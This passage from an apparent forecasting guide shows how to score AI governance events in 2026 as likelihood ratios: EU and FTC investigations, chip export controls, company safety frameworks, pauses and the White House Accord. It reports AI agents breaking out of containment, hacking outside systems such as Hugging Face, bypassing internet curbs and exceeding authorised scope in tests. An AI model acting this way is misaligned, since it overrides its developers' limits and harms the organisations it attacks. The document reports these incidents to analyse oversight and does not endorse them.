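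The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A tracker that accepted both dates could easily count the same requests twice.

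Mondaq explains that the Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the Commission didn't say how many companies received it. Borak reported that more than 30 companies had received requests and linked the requests to hacking incidents involving AI models, which could lead a forecaster to conclude wrongly that the Commission was questioning all of them about loss of control. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, so not receiving a request isn't evidence that a company was being ignored.

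Even the safety requests justified only a small update. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the summer's hacking incidents on 31 July. A fairly passive regulator would probably also have sent some questions once its powers began.

The AI Office's later actions are better evidence. The two companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 6 November it sent both companies more questions about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Experts from a panel of 60 independent specialists helped write the questions,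 according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel partly makes up for the office's small staff. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests so far. The sources also suggested that the Commission could get around the AI Act's research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to properly assess the risks of internal research.

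A forecaster should make part of her update on the Bloomberg report alone. Suppose the requests had moved her forecast to 9.45%, as in the table, and she thought formal proceedings were 57% likely. Her forecast would fall to 9.29% if the Commission opened them and rise to 9.68% if it decided not to. If the Bloomberg report raises the chance of proceedings to 85%, her forecast should fall to 9.34% immediately. Opening proceedings would then lower it by only about a twentieth of a percentage point, while a decision not to proceed would raise it by about a third of a point.

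### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord at the White House the day before. The FTC had already opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so the accord can't have prompted it.

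Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies legal demands for documents. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

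The FTC's investigation was more surprising than the Commission's requests because the United States has no federal law on frontier AI, and Trump had called warnings about AI a "HOAX" earlier in September (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). A forecaster who had expected no federal action should have come to see federal enforcement as somewhat more likely.

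She should be more cautious about whether the investigation will reduce the risk of catastrophe. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. It would have a fairly clear case against a company that lied about its safeguards, but a harder one against a company that honestly described a dangerous model. Infobae also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If the FTC takes that view of the incidents, its remedies may have little to do with containment.

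The FTC could still help through a settlement like the one it reached with Facebook. In 2012 it finalised an order requiring Facebook to have outside privacy assessments for 20 years, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require outside checks on how the developer contains its models. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing to sell shares to the public that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, but companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such filings, so this is weak evidence that either will happen.

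The investigation could also make some outside evaluators reluctant to examine accidents, if they expect legal demands whenever they do. It covers METR, an independent research group that both companies used to analyse their incidents.

Eight state attorneys general went further than the FTC on 14 October, when each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A lawsuit takes more commitment than a demand for documents, so it is better evidence that the authority is serious. But these suits concern child safety, so their likelihood ratio for loss of control is close to 1.

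### Why an investigation can raise the forecast

An investigation shows that a regulator is supervising a company and suspects something has gone wrong there. Whether it should raise or lower a forecast of AI risk depends largely on what was already public.

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a developer contains its models well or whether its regulator is firm. She thinks these four combinations are equally likely:

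| Containment | Regulator | Chance of an investigation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Firm | 80% | 12% |
| Poor | Passive | 30% | 13% |
| Good | Firm | 20% | 6% |
| Good | Passive | 5% | 7% |

The forecaster's initial forecast is 9.5%. If the regulator announces an investigation without warning, her forecast should rise to 11.1%, because most investigations happen when containment is poor. If the developer has already admitted that its models escaped, she already knows that containment is poor. Her forecast is then 12.5% before the announcement and 12.3% after it, because the only new information is that the regulator is more likely to be firm.

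The European and American investigations mostly concern incidents that the companies had already disclosed. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents soon afterwards. A forecaster who had already raised her estimate because of these incidents shouldn't raise it again when a regulator investigates them.

An investigation can still uncover new failures. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the companies had reported incidents but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The extra questions she announced were mildly good news about oversight, but her account of the companies was bad news about containment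 and could easily justify a larger update. A rubric that allows only one score for "EU investigates AI developers" would combine these two updates.

### How to score the absence of a fine

By early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for four months without fining a model provider. Other EU laws suggest that this is far too soon to draw conclusions:

| Law | Rules began to apply | First fine on a large technology company | Gap |
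|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection law, in France | May 2018 | Google, €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months |
| Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | Apple and Meta, €700 million in total, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 | X, €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months |
| Data protection law, in Ireland | May 2018 | Twitter, €450,000, December 2020 | 31 months |

Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph argues that this early activity made platforms take the law more seriously, although no fine followed in the first year. Ireland's regulator was slow even though many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The AI Act avoids relying on national regulators by letting the Commission fine model providers directly. But the AI Office has fewer staff and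 less experience than the Commission had for the platform cases.

These precedents help set expectations for AI, though four cases can't support an exact estimate. In the next example, the forecaster knows that a serious breach of the rules has occurred and has already included it in her estimate. As before, she puts the risk at 9% with a firm regulator and 10% with a passive one, and initially considers the two equally likely.

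| Time without a fine | Chance a firm regulator would have issued one | Chance a passive regulator would have | Chance that the regulator is firm | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3% | 0% | 49% | 9.51% |
| 1 year | 20% | 2% | 45% | 9.55% |
| 2 years | 45% | 5% | 37% | 9.63% |
| 3 years | 75% | 10% | 22% | 9.78% |
| 5 years | 95% | 15% | 6% | 9.94% |

After four months without a fine, her forecast has barely moved, but after five years she has withdrawn almost all the credit she gave the regulator. The forecast rises slowly while there is no fine, and would fall sharply if the regulator issued one. She should write her own version of the second and third columns now, because otherwise she will be tempted in 2029 to decide that three years without a fine is too short to count as evidence.

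The calculation is valid only if the regulator knew about a breach and had the power to punish it. There will also be no fines if developers obey the rules because they fear the regulator, and that would be a success. A lack of fines is also uninformative about older models until their transition period ends. The forecaster should also check for results other than fines, since a binding promise to improve containment would be better than many fines.

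### When officials slow AI for other reasons

Some official actions make AI development slower or more expensive for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. They can still reduce risk, but only if they prevent dangerous activity, move it to more careful developers, or delay it long enough for someone to make it safer.

In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for connecting data centres to its power grid. A pause like this leaves existing data centres running, and companies can build new ones in other states. Suppose it held up 15% of the computing capacity that American developers planned to add, for six months, and they found other sites for two-thirds of it. Only 5% of the new capacity would be late, which is an average delay of about nine days across all of it. (A single company with most of its plans in Texas could lose much more.)

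A nine-day delay might slightly affect a forecast that ends in 2027. For a forecast that runs to 2100, it matters only if somebody uses the time, for instance to improve containment before training a larger model. The pause could even be bad news if it pushed construction to countries with weaker oversight, or if it showed that companies were expanding faster than the forecaster had thought. A ratio of 1.00 seems about right unless she has evidence that a particular frontier developer had to cancel or postpone a training run.

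American export controls are harder to score. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, mainly to limit China's military capabilities. It later tightened the rules, but in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

The chip export controls clearly constrain Chinese developers, but they may not reduce the total computing power used for AI. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell a chip intended for China to an American developer instead, so the controls mostly affect who has the computing power. Supporters can argue that this lowers the risk by keeping the number of frontier developers small and giving the leaders enough of a lead to spend time on safety. Critics can reply that the leaders may simply use the lead to go faster,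 and that China will build its own chip industry, over which the United States would have less influence.

How American developers use their lead could partly settle the disagreement. If they delay risky models when their Chinese rivals fall behind, the ratio for the controls should be below 1. If they don't, it should be close to 1, or above 1 if the controls also make an international agreement harder to reach. A reasonable starting ratio for the original controls is 0.98, if we treat them as a complete surprise.

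A forecaster should score the relaxation consistently with the original controls. If she thought the controls reduced risk only slightly in 2022, she shouldn't treat their partial removal as a large increase in risk. Someone who started with a ratio of 0.98 might use 1.01 for the relaxation, since many restrictions remained. She could go slightly higher because the government accepted a share of the sales in return, which suggests that it might bargain away other restrictions too. Export controls would reduce the risk of catastrophe more directly if the government approved sales only to buyers that met safety conditions, such as secure containment and outside testing.

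## How should voluntary commitments and non-binding accords be scored?

A forecaster scoring a company's voluntary commitment, or an announcement of talks between two governments, has to judge how likely the parties are to do what they said. Nobody can force them to follow through the way a regulator can force a company to pay a fine.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning it. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice, so an actor is unlikely to take it without meaning what it conveys. A web page about a developer's dedication to safety is close to cheap talk. Shelving a finished model is a costly signal, because the developer gives up sales and perhaps its lead over a rival.

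In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the leading developers are equally likely to be restrained or unrestrained. Restrained developers would hold back a dangerous model even if doing so seriously harmed their own interests. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 9% if they are restrained and 11% if they aren't, so her forecast is 10%. The government then invites them to sign a general safety pledge. She thinks there is a 95% chance that restrained developers would sign and an 80% chance that unrestrained ones would, since signing requires no sacrifice and refusing looks bad.

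If the developers sign, her forecast falls to 9.9%. If they refuse, it rises to 10.6%. The refusal is therefore much stronger evidence than the signature, though few trackers would record it as an event. If the developers instead shelved a profitable model, which she considers five times as likely if they are restrained as if they are not, her forecast would fall to 9.3%.

Public promises usually give a company some reason to keep them, because breaking them can be embarrassing. Some employees may have joined because of a promise, and journalists will quote it back if the company changes course. But the company faces that embarrassment only if outsiders can tell that it has broken its word.

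### Four things to score

The proposal here is to score a voluntary commitment in four parts, each on its own date:

| Part | What the forecaster should ask | When to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Would a careless company have refused to make it? | When the company announces it |
| Precision | Could a stranger tell, by some date, that the company had broken it? | At the announcement, and whenever someone adds a deadline or definition |
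| Conduct | Has the company done something costly that it would not have done anyway? | When evidence appears |
| Withdrawal | How much was the forecaster still relying on the promise? | When the company drops or weakens it |

A single score for "company makes safety commitment" would give most of the credit on the first day, when the forecaster knows least. It would also give her no way to lower the score if the company quietly weakens the commitment two years later by replacing "will" with "may".

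Accords between governments need the same four scores, although a government that ignores an accord may have less to fear from customers and employees than a company does.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 technology companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model.

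Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. They scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately assigned all 480 scores, and the whole group then settled the disagreements.

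The average score was 53%, and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The standard deviation was 19.5 percentage points, so a forecaster who applied the average to every company would be badly wrong about several.

Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but that doesn't match the companies' individual scores.) The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Scores on some individual indicators were lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, which they did by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company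 got credit for helping citizens understand AI.

The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score, at 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had little to mark. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also a form of advertising. Neither result is much evidence that companies keep promises when doing so is expensive.

The companies that signed first, in July 2023, scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were a better fit. If so, the commitments partly describe what those companies were doing anyway. The promise may still make it harder for a company to abandon a practice, but a forecaster who had already counted the practice shouldn't lower her risk estimate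 again because of the promise.

### Missing evidence is not proof of a breach

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without publishing anything. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to disclose what they did. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security details secret, since a full description would help thieves.

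A forecaster can still learn a little when a company publishes too little to earn the point. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that a company protects its weights as promised. A company that does so has a 40% chance of publishing enough detail to earn the point, and one that doesn't has a 5% chance. If the researchers find nothing, she should lower her estimate from 60% to 49%, and if they find good evidence, she should raise it to 92%. If she treated a score of zero as proof of a broken promise, she would lower it to 0%. But when the promise is to report publicly, failing to publish does break it.

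The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. They chose to reward any constructive step that met a minimum standard because the wording of the commitments gave them little other basis for scoring.

The 53% figure isn't the probability that an AI company will keep a safety promise. Secrecy might make it too low, easy promises might make it too high, and it counts protecting model weights from theft no more than teaching students about AI. A forecaster worried about catastrophe should look at the promises that affect that risk and at the few companies that train frontier models.

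The study's most useful result for a rubric may be how often the two scorers disagreed. They gave different initial scores in 117 of the 480 cases, about a quarter, and vague wording in the commitments was a main reason. If careful researchers can't agree on whether a company has kept a commitment, the company is unlikely to be caught breaking it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also suggest that companies report what they have done, for instance after six months.

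### How firm are the companies' safety frameworks?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It is usually longer and more technical than a pledge to a government, so it ought to be more precise.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) offered an early scheme for judging these documents, when only four companies had published a safety framework. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, while transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check.

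The rubric gives the criteria no weights and advises against adding up the grades, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even with an A for everything else. A footnote suggests multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, because a perfect framework that nobody follows is useless. External scrutiny is a little different because it can make a company more likely to follow its framework and also helps the forecaster find out whether it did.

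*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) later applied a much more detailed scheme to 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have promised far more without inventing anything new.

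The relevant figure for a forecast of loss of control is the median score for measures against that risk, which was even lower, at 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Most frameworks also let the company's leaders decide whether to pause, in phrases such as "may consider", which seem almost impossible to violate.

Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored documents, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than what it has written. But the documents do show how commitments change, because two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it had removed that commitment. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, and changed this to say that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the historical rate as an example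 of dangerously fast AI research, and replaced that figure with the word "substantially". It also began to take into account the risk already posed by competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own.

Neither company clearly explained the changes. Some could be sensible corrections, and a company can tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public version. A forecaster who can't tell which happened should make a small upward update, perhaps a ratio of 1.01 for each company, and remember that these promises were already weak. Most trackers would miss the revisions, because a new version of a safety framework looks like good news unless someone compares it with the old one.

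### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic's withdrawal was much more visible. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

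Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, since the danger may barely change if four developers are about to build equally dangerous systems and one of them stops.

Critics reply that every developer can use the same argument. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and Meta also judge some risks relative to what competitors have released, and they report researchers' concern that such conditions could let standards fall across the industry, with each company lowering its safeguards because the others have and none technically breaking a promise. Anthropic has also now exempted itself from its pledge in a close race, when a company is most tempted to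 continue and the pledge would have mattered most. Defenders can answer that fixed standards put whichever company keeps them at a disadvantage, so the remedy has to be an agreement or a law that covers everyone.

The size of the update depends on what a forecaster believed before February. In the earlier policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. A careful reader might have thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would stop alone, and that stopping would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%. Her forecast would then have been 9.85%. If the rewrite lowered her estimate of the chance of stopping to 10%, her forecast should have risen to 9.95%, about 1.01 times the earlier figure.

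Withdrawing a promise can be more informative than making it. A company can leave an irrelevant pledge on its website indefinitely, so it has little reason to accept bad publicity for removing one unless it expects the pledge to constrain it. On that reading, the rewrite suggested that Anthropic expected to reach capabilities for which its safeguards would fall short. Forecasters who already expected this should not count it as new evidence.

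A more charitable reading is that an honest company withdraws promises it no longer expects to keep. A dishonest company would leave them up and break them, so a rubric that deducts points for open withdrawal but not for silent neglect would favor the dishonest company. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, published extensive reasons. That openness is a reason to trust Anthropic's remaining promises slightly more, though it doesn't restore the lost constraint.

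### Pauses and a shelved release

Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a broader pause, covering the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

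OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

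All of this conduct cost more than signing a pledge, but an unrestrained company might have done much of it too. By August the incidents were public and regulators were asking questions. Carrying on as before would have risked lawsuits and angry customers, so even a careless company had reasons to stop for two weeks.

The August pause was too short to affect OpenAI's plans much. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The September pause is better evidence of restraint because it was broader and had no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, though it makes that judgment itself. The forecaster should give the pause more credit if OpenAI publishes an account of the new safeguards when it resumes.

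The shelved release is a different kind of evidence because OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests before the model reached the public, as safety frameworks are supposed to ensure. But customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, so a company interested only in profit might also have held it back. The forecaster might therefore judge that a restrained developer was 1.5 times as likely to make this decision as an unrestrained one, rather than five times as likely, as in the earlier example.

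Anthropic's decision to halt outside evaluations is ambiguous evidence. Those evaluations had caused real break-ins, so stopping them prevented harm but also reduced outside checking while the halt lasted. The pause on training environments is simpler to score, because Anthropic gave up some progress on its own models.

The scores below are proposals. Each row starts from 10%, uses the earlier figures of 9% for restrained developers and 11% for unrestrained ones, and assumes the forecaster already knows about the break-ins.

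| Conduct | Main reason for a small score | Times likelier if restrained | Forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Short, and under heavy public pressure | 1.3 | 9.87% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI decides when to resume | 1.8 | 9.71% | 0.97 |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | An unreliable model is also a poor product | 1.5 | 9.80% | 0.98 |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Partial, and lasted only weeks | 1.2 | 9.91% | 0.99 |

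None of these cases shows what either company would do if stopping meant losing the lead to a rival for good. Anthropic's February policy rewrite concerns that situation, so its pauses in August don't contradict it, and a forecaster shouldn't treat the two as offsetting evidence. A much stronger signal would be a developer that held back a commercially attractive model for months while a competitor released an equivalent one, without a public accident to explain the delay.

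### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

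The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models during training and use, including for attempts to hack or reach other systems in unintended ways. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess it, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text.

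The signatures alone deserve very little credit. Refusing a president's invitation in front of competitors would have been awkward, so careless companies had almost as much reason to sign as careful ones. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but aren't among the six. Their absence would be a bad sign only if the White House had asked them to sign.

How much the Accord adds varies by company. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety, and Anthropic had already promised roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its own procedures. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at only 10% for their commitments on outside audits, so those companies have more to change. The Accord's timing could also matter, because Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

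The Accord was imprecise when the companies signed it. It sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor (Kumari, *US AI accord*). *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow question and receive a favourable report. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but she is right that two companies could satisfy the same sentence with very different amounts of scrutiny.

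Some follow-up has happened since. On 4 October, Trump announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) links the task force's first "action" to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force then formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Adopting a charter takes little effort, but having a group of officials assigned to follow up makes it a little harder for companies to ignore what they signed.

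The more important change came on 3 December, when officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A forecaster should score the meeting as an increase in precision, because nobody could have said in November that a company was late.

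Suppose she thinks the Accord would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.7% if all six companies carried it out properly. In September she thought there was a 20% chance that they would, so her forecast was 9.94%. The new dates raise that chance to 40% and lower her forecast to 9.88%. She expects to raise the chance to 50% if all six hire auditors on time and to cut it to 20% if any of them doesn't. Her January forecast will then be either 9.85% or 9.94%. To be consistent with her current forecast of 9.88%, she must think it two-thirds likely that all six will meet the deadline.

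She shouldn't go to 9.7% in January even if every company names an auditor, because hiring one is the easy part. She most needs to know whether the auditors see the models and records they ask for, whether they can publish criticism, and whether any company changes its plans as a result.

The 2023 commitments are a rough guide to what will happen. Five of the six signatories also made those commitments, and Wang and colleagues gave them an average score of 71%. The example uses a lower figure, 40%, because all six companies must do the work properly, whereas the 71% includes credit for partial steps and for things the companies would have done anyway.

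### Embedded evaluators and the US–China dialogue

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, coordinate on the pace of progress and seek international cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which isn't a commitment.

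Embedded evaluators could learn far more than auditors who visit once a year. They might see a model misbehave during training, months before its release, and they would be harder to mislead. This makes the promise more demanding than the Accord's audits. The promise also fits Anthropic's February argument unusually well, because if competitors accept the same burden, none can cite the others as a reason to drop it.

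The value of the pledges depends on how freely evaluators can speak. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss at will, and who needs permission to speak, is more like a consultant than an independent evaluator. A forecaster should therefore look for the evaluators' names, a description of what they can see, and a written right to publish their findings without the company's approval.

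The US–China dialogue is harder to score because the parties have said less about what it will involve. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next day, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

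Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier, so their willingness to discuss AI safety wasn't new. The incident channel is more useful because it has a specific purpose. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered it, and both governments might avoid treating an accident as an act of war. The channel matters more for forecasts of AI-related conflict than for forecasts of loss of control, unless the governments also use it to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their own models.

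In December, the forecaster should first check whether the exchange planned for November took place. A meeting with technical experts and an agreed procedure for reporting incidents would justify more credit than the announcement did. If no meeting took place, she should take back most of the little credit she had given.

The next table proposes ratios for all three promises. The middle columns are alternatives, so a forecaster switches from one to the other as evidence arrives and never multiplies their ratios together.

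| Promise | Ratio when announced | Ratio if fully carried out | Evidence that would justify moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | 0.99 | 0.97 | Auditors with real access, and a company that changes its plans because of them |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.99 | 0.95 | Named evaluators who can publish without permission |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | 0.99 | 0.98 | Regular meetings, and use of the channel in a real incident |

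The announcement ratios are nearly identical because making an announcement takes little effort in all three cases. A forecaster could reasonably use 1.00 for any of them and wait for further evidence.

### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

A voluntary commitment's effect on future legislation could easily be larger than its direct effect on safety. Supporters say such commitments let companies and officials try out rules before a legislature makes them compulsory, while critics say they give politicians an excuse to do nothing.

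Recent history supports the view that voluntary commitments shape what later laws contain. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models now requires developers who sign it to supply one, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and lets the state fine them for violating it. Legislators could see that several companies already had frameworks, which made it hard to argue that writing one was impossible. The companies also said they intended to follow their 2023 commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

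A law that enforces a company's own framework is only as strong as that framework, and the median one scores 18%. Such a law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to weaken the framework, because a promise to "notify" somebody could lead to a fine, while a statement that the company "may notify" them could not. This might partly explain why some frameworks have become vaguer, though the revisions that Stelling and colleagues examined can't show the companies' motives.

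The critics have better evidence at the federal level. Crowell & Moring describe the Accord as a light approach that the White House chose amid growing calls for regulation, and Trump called it "self-policing". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Three years after the first White House commitments, no federal law on frontier AI has replaced them.

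The promises probably didn't cause that delay, though. Trump opposed strict regulation before the Accord, so he would probably have resisted a law anyway. The Accord also didn't stop Representative Trahan from publishing her outline of the FRONTIER Act in November, and its text says that turning the four layers into law "may make sense". The evidence so far suggests that promises can shape a law once a legislature wants one, and can give officials who don't want one an excuse to oppose it.

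For a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, a federal law like the FRONTIER Act, at the likelihood ratio of 0.93 proposed earlier, would lower the forecast to about 9.4%. If the Accord made such a law 10 percentage points less likely, that displacement would raise her forecast by about 0.06 points. This would have cancelled out the Accord's direct benefit in September, which also lowered the forecast by 0.06 points. She can therefore score the Accord at 1.00 if she thinks it made a federal law modestly less likely, even if she doesn't think it ruled one out.

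The signatories' lobbying will provide a good test once the full text of the FRONTIER Act is public. They have said they are committed to the four layers with or without a law, so a law requiring the same checks should take little from them except flexibility. If they support putting the layers into law, that strengthens the case that voluntary commitments help lead to legislation. If a company opposes a legal duty to hire the auditor it has already promised to hire, the forecaster should lower her probabilities that a federal law will pass and that the company meant its promise.

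## How should linked events be combined?

The ratios proposed so far each cover one event, but governance events tend to come in clusters. In the months after an AI system does something alarming, the company may pause its work, senators may ask questions, regulators may demand documents and the White House may invite companies to sign a pledge. A forecaster who multiplies the ratios for all these events can easily count the same news several times. She can also mistake a useful law for a harmful one because it came with the bad news that prompted it.

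### When an incident causes the response

Strong governance responses tend to come when AI has just begun to look more dangerous. For example, in the 2023 workshop forecasts reported by Aldred, US limits on computing capacity by 2025 were three times as likely after a moderate AI catastrophe (30% against 10%).

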